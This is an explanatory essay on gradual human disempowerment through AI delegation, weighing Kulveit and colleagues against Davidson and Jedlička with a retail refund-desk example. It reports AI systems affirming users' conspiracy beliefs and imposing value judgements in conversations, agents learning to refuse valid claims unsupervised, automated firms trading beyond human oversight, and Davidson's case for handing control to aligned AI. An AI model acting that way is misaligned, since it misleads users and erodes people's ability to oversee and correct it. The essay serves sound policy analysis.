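Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. If clerks at the American branch spent four minutes on each of its 10,000 weekly requests, review would cost just over $1 million a year. A competitor that skipped review could use that money to cut prices.

Davidson accepts that people will do almost none of the work, but doubts that competition forces them to give up control. An owner can let AI systems run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits and the right to change its aims. Also, only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people could agree on limits. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. This is a good argument about those leaders, but thousands of retailers can't agree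 on limits so easily and would probably need a government to set common rules.

A thousand sensible replacements often add up to a good result, but not when part of the cost falls on others. Suppose 100 retailers use a courier that has a staffed phone line for unusual problems. A retailer that replaces its clerks with an agent saves $10,000 a year, but it also stops calling the line. The courier then cuts staff, and slower answers cost each of the 100 retailers $200. The retailer that switched is $9,800 better off. If all 100 switch, each saves $10,000 but loses $20,000 because of the slower answers.

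If the cost were $50 instead of $200, they would all come out $5,000 ahead. The example shows that individually sensible decisions can do harm together, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure that either.

### Whether people would resist

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how delegation could become permanent. An institution that considers human judgement slow and expensive bypasses it, so people get less practice. Their judgement then seems even less worth waiting for, and the institution delegates more, until nobody can effectively challenge the AI's decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation can keep both the legal right and the physical access to switch a system off, but have no workable alternative to it. The refund branch is already close to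 this position if it has five clerks and would need 17 to replace the agent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance as AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a single worldwide decline in human agency is unlikely. Davidson argues that if the process is gradual, people can study it as it happens and respond better than they could today.

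The historical evidence only partly supports this objection. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and lists lock-in among the forces that shape how societies adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and policing could make protest less effective, and that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. A clerk knows when she has lost her job, but customers may not notice that a retailer has stopped offering repairs because its agent never suggests them.

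Jedlička's objection shows that permanent disempowerment isn't the natural endpoint of present trends, but he thinks serious social conflict is quite likely instead.

### Everyone loses power, or nearly everyone

Davidson's most important objection is that the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. He estimates that all people losing power even though AI is technically aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China or the big AI companies would lose control of systems that did what they wanted.

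Rulers could lose power the way the refund manager did, by keeping formal authority while real authority moved elsewhere. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the taxes it collects. A president who signs whatever the government's AI systems prepare could end up in a similar position if those systems serve the institution rather than the president. However, English kings noticed when they were losing power. One was executed after losing a civil war, and another fled a revolution, so the comparison also supports the view that rulers fight back.

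For most people, the two outcomes differ less than the dispute suggests. The refund clerk and the customer lose their influence whether it passes to AI systems or to a few owners. The claim that most people could lose influence is easier to defend than the claim that everyone will. An organisation that wants to guard against the more likely danger should therefore make sure that many people, and not only one powerful person at the top, can still affect its decisions.

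### Many firms, one model

A firm can check its own AI carefully and still add to a problem that appears only across firms. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a well-qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If all ten use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 30%. The real difference is smaller because human recruiters share prejudices too, but one of them might still judge her application differently.

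Firms may not be able to restore this variety by writing different instructions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared a Llama model before and after the training that aligns it with its developer's values. Training made the model much less able to change its recommendation when a firm's circumstances justified a change. It also changed how the model ranked the interests of different stakeholders. Commercial GPT and Claude models were about as rigid or more so.

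Park also calculates how far a firm's instructions would have to shift a model that recommends option B with probability p before it favoured option A. The minimum shift, in a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). This is 0.51 if the model recommends B 90% of the time and 2.76 if it does so 99.9% of the time. A firm can reverse a weak preference with a small shift, but reversing a strong one may take a larger shift than the limit set by the supplier's training allows. Park's experiments used invented scenarios with simple choices, so they can't show how often real firms reach that limit.

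AI systems may also start to respond mainly to other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because it is faster, and eventually form a closed network with no commercial reason to protect people's well-being. At the retailer, this could begin when the courier's agent offers compensation only for claims that arrive within 30 seconds of a damage report. A clerk needs four minutes, so the retailer leaves these claims to its agent. The courier's insurer then automates its claims handling too, and soon no employee at any of the three firms reads a typical claim.

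Each firm still has human owners, and the retailer's human customers can still shop elsewhere, so a fully closed network is hard to imagine in the kettle trade. It is easier to imagine between businesses that never deal with the public, where nobody outside would notice that people had stopped taking part.

### The cost of leaving a Chinese model

A report published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) offers some evidence on how hard it is to stop using a model. The Republican chairmen of two US House committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. In the foreword, they warn that once such a technology is deeply embedded, removing it "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also reports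 the warning as a forecast for AI models.

The estimate of years comes from the spread of DJI drones and from telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. For AI models, the chairmen write that replacement "can take months of work". DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

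How easily a firm can switch models seems to depend more on how it has built a model into its systems than on how much it uses the model. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts, but we can't tell from that figure how long a switch would take. Hidden dependence is harder to deal with. Anysphere built a model for its coding tool Cursor on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. Until then, a firm that used Cursor couldn't have planned to stop using the Moonshot model, because it didn't know it was using it.

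Open weights also reduce one kind of lock-in. Unlike a firm that rents a closed American model, a company that has downloaded an open one can keep running it on its own servers even if the developer raises prices or withdraws newer versions, and can retrain it to escape some of the limits that Park describes.

*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) presents the findings as evidence of a Chinese strategy. For political and security reasons, the chairmen want the government to support American alternatives. Their security concerns may be justified, but a firm can become just as dependent on an American model. Their proposed "AI bill of materials", which would tell buyers which models a product contains, would help with dependence on any supplier.

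### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They couldn't see what happened to people after most conversations, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these three problems. A Claude model rated the conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

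| What the conversation could distort | Example | Rate of severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's conspiracy theory | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says what to prioritise | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to a relative, and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The risk was greatest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and close to zero in software development. Some users later regretted messages Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

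In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who gave feedback rather than in how people use AI. Users also rated conversations with such potential more positively than average. According to Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. Training models on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

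Two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they suggest a link between the two papers. If people working with AI express values that aren't really theirs and outcompete people working without it, more and more important work could drift away from what people want. But the study didn't test this. It covered single consumer conversations, not decisions by firms or governments.

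The two kinds of disempowerment can also occur separately. A clerk may have accurate beliefs and act on her own values while her employer ignores her. An AI agent that never talks to staff could take over all of the refund desk's work without distorting anyone's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill or deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. A person who navigates by GPS instead of the stars can still go where she wants. To assess the institutional claim, we would need to know whether people can still change what an organisation does, which a chat log can't show.

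### Boundaries that a competitor might not keep

Kulveit and colleagues consider mandatory oversight and limits on AI's autonomy worthwhile, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more such a rule reduces a firm's profit, the stronger the firm's incentive to get around it. A control boundary meant to protect human agency therefore has to survive competition from firms that delegate more. Reviewing every refund, which costs $1 million a year, probably wouldn't survive, but some other boundaries cost much less.

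**Keeping the choice of aims.** People at the branch could decide how generous it should be to customers, what counts as fair treatment and which trade-offs the agent may make. If ten employees spend two working days a year on this at $50 an hour, it costs $8,000, or about 1.5 cents per request. A competitor that skips it saves almost nothing on staff, but could gain a good deal if its agent learns to refuse borderline claims because this raises profits, and nobody at the firm asks whether that is acceptable. Letting people choose the aims therefore costs little unless they choose one that reduces profits, in which case they need support from customers or the law.

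If the agent proposes three aims and managers pick one, the agent may have real authority over the aims as well, even though managers made the choice. Managers and some of the people who bear the consequences, such as clerks and customers, should write down what they want before anyone asks the agent what is achievable.

**Keeping the ability to work without AI.** The branch's weekly practice without AI costs about $15,600 a year, or 3 cents per request. If a week without the agent would cost an extra $200,000 with staff out of practice, the practice pays for itself when such a week comes more often than about once in 13 years. A competitor that skips the practice could have slightly lower costs for a decade, and an impatient investor might prefer it. But the practice is worth more if both retailers use the same model, because a failure then hits both at once and the one with practised staff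 can win the other's customers.

Staff practice isn't enough to reverse the delegation if the retailer can't get its data out of the supplier's system, or if the courier no longer answers the phone. The branch would also have to test a second model on its own claims and keep a contact at the courier who can settle a claim by hand. No retailer can on its own keep the courier's phone line open, so that needs an agreement between firms or a legal requirement.

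**Reviewing delegations as a whole.** If the retailer approves each tool separately, it won't see that four departments depend on one model. Once a year, it could list which decisions AI makes in practice, which of them share a model, how long it would take to move each one elsewhere, and where only another AI checks the result. DoorDash was able to tell which model would take six months to replace and which ones it could drop at once, but many firms probably couldn't.

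A competitor gains little by skipping the review, because the list costs little to make, but it gains more by ignoring the findings, since a second supplier or a slower process costs money every year. The retailer could make the findings harder to ignore by deciding beforehand what would trigger a change, such as one model affecting more than half of its important decisions.

Even a thorough review covers only one firm. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A regulator that collected such figures could see that 100 retailers had chosen the same model, and could set minimum standards for them all. These standards would protect careful firms from being undercut by domestic competitors, but not by firms in countries without such standards.

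### Delegation as a way to gain agency

A refund clerk who no longer types order numbers for eight hours a day hasn't obviously lost anything she valued. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the view that automation frees people for creative and meaningful work. If human agency means forming one's own aims, deciding on them and changing course, time and capable help increase it. A shop owner who can't afford a lawyer has more control over her business if an AI explains her lease. A rule that made her do such things unaided would protect her skill but leave her with fewer choices.

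*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) agrees that people have always relied on tools and on one another, and that institutions shouldn't preserve manual work for its own sake. It adds that AI may give more agency to the people who write the instructions and approve the exceptions, and less to those who only receive the result. At the refund desk, the head of operations may gain agency while the customer loses the chance to explain her case to someone who can change the outcome.

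Delegation also expands people's choices only if they keep an income and some control over their time. The clerk benefits if she moves to better work or a shorter week on the same pay, but not if she loses her job and can't find another. These are reasons to share the gains and give customers a way to appeal, not to keep entering orders by hand. Customers could also use AI themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with automated institutions. A customer's agent might argue with the retailer's agent far more persistently than she would.

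### If AI becomes well aligned

Davidson thinks it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI", because people are often selfish and incompetent. An AI that understood what they wanted and pursued it better than they could would give them more of what they care about. Once there is strong evidence that an AI is aligned in this way, a person who insists on approving every step mostly adds delay and errors. He also expects AI systems to help solve the remaining alignment problems, so a world of slightly misaligned AI may not last long enough for gradual disempowerment to play out.

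If he is right, many approval steps should disappear, just as the branch should stop reviewing small refunds when the agent's error rate falls. But current alignment methods are imperfect, and it is hard to verify that a system is well aligned when the system itself produces much of the evidence. An organisation loses little by keeping a way to return decisions to people if the AI turns out to be trustworthy, and that option could be invaluable if it doesn't.

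Better alignment also leaves open whose wishes the AI should follow. If the retailer wanted to refuse valid claims, an agent perfectly aligned with the retailer would do so more consistently than the clerks did. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about whole societies, which could drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its owner asked. An agent aligned with everyone affected would be much better, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the customer's interests against the retailer's.
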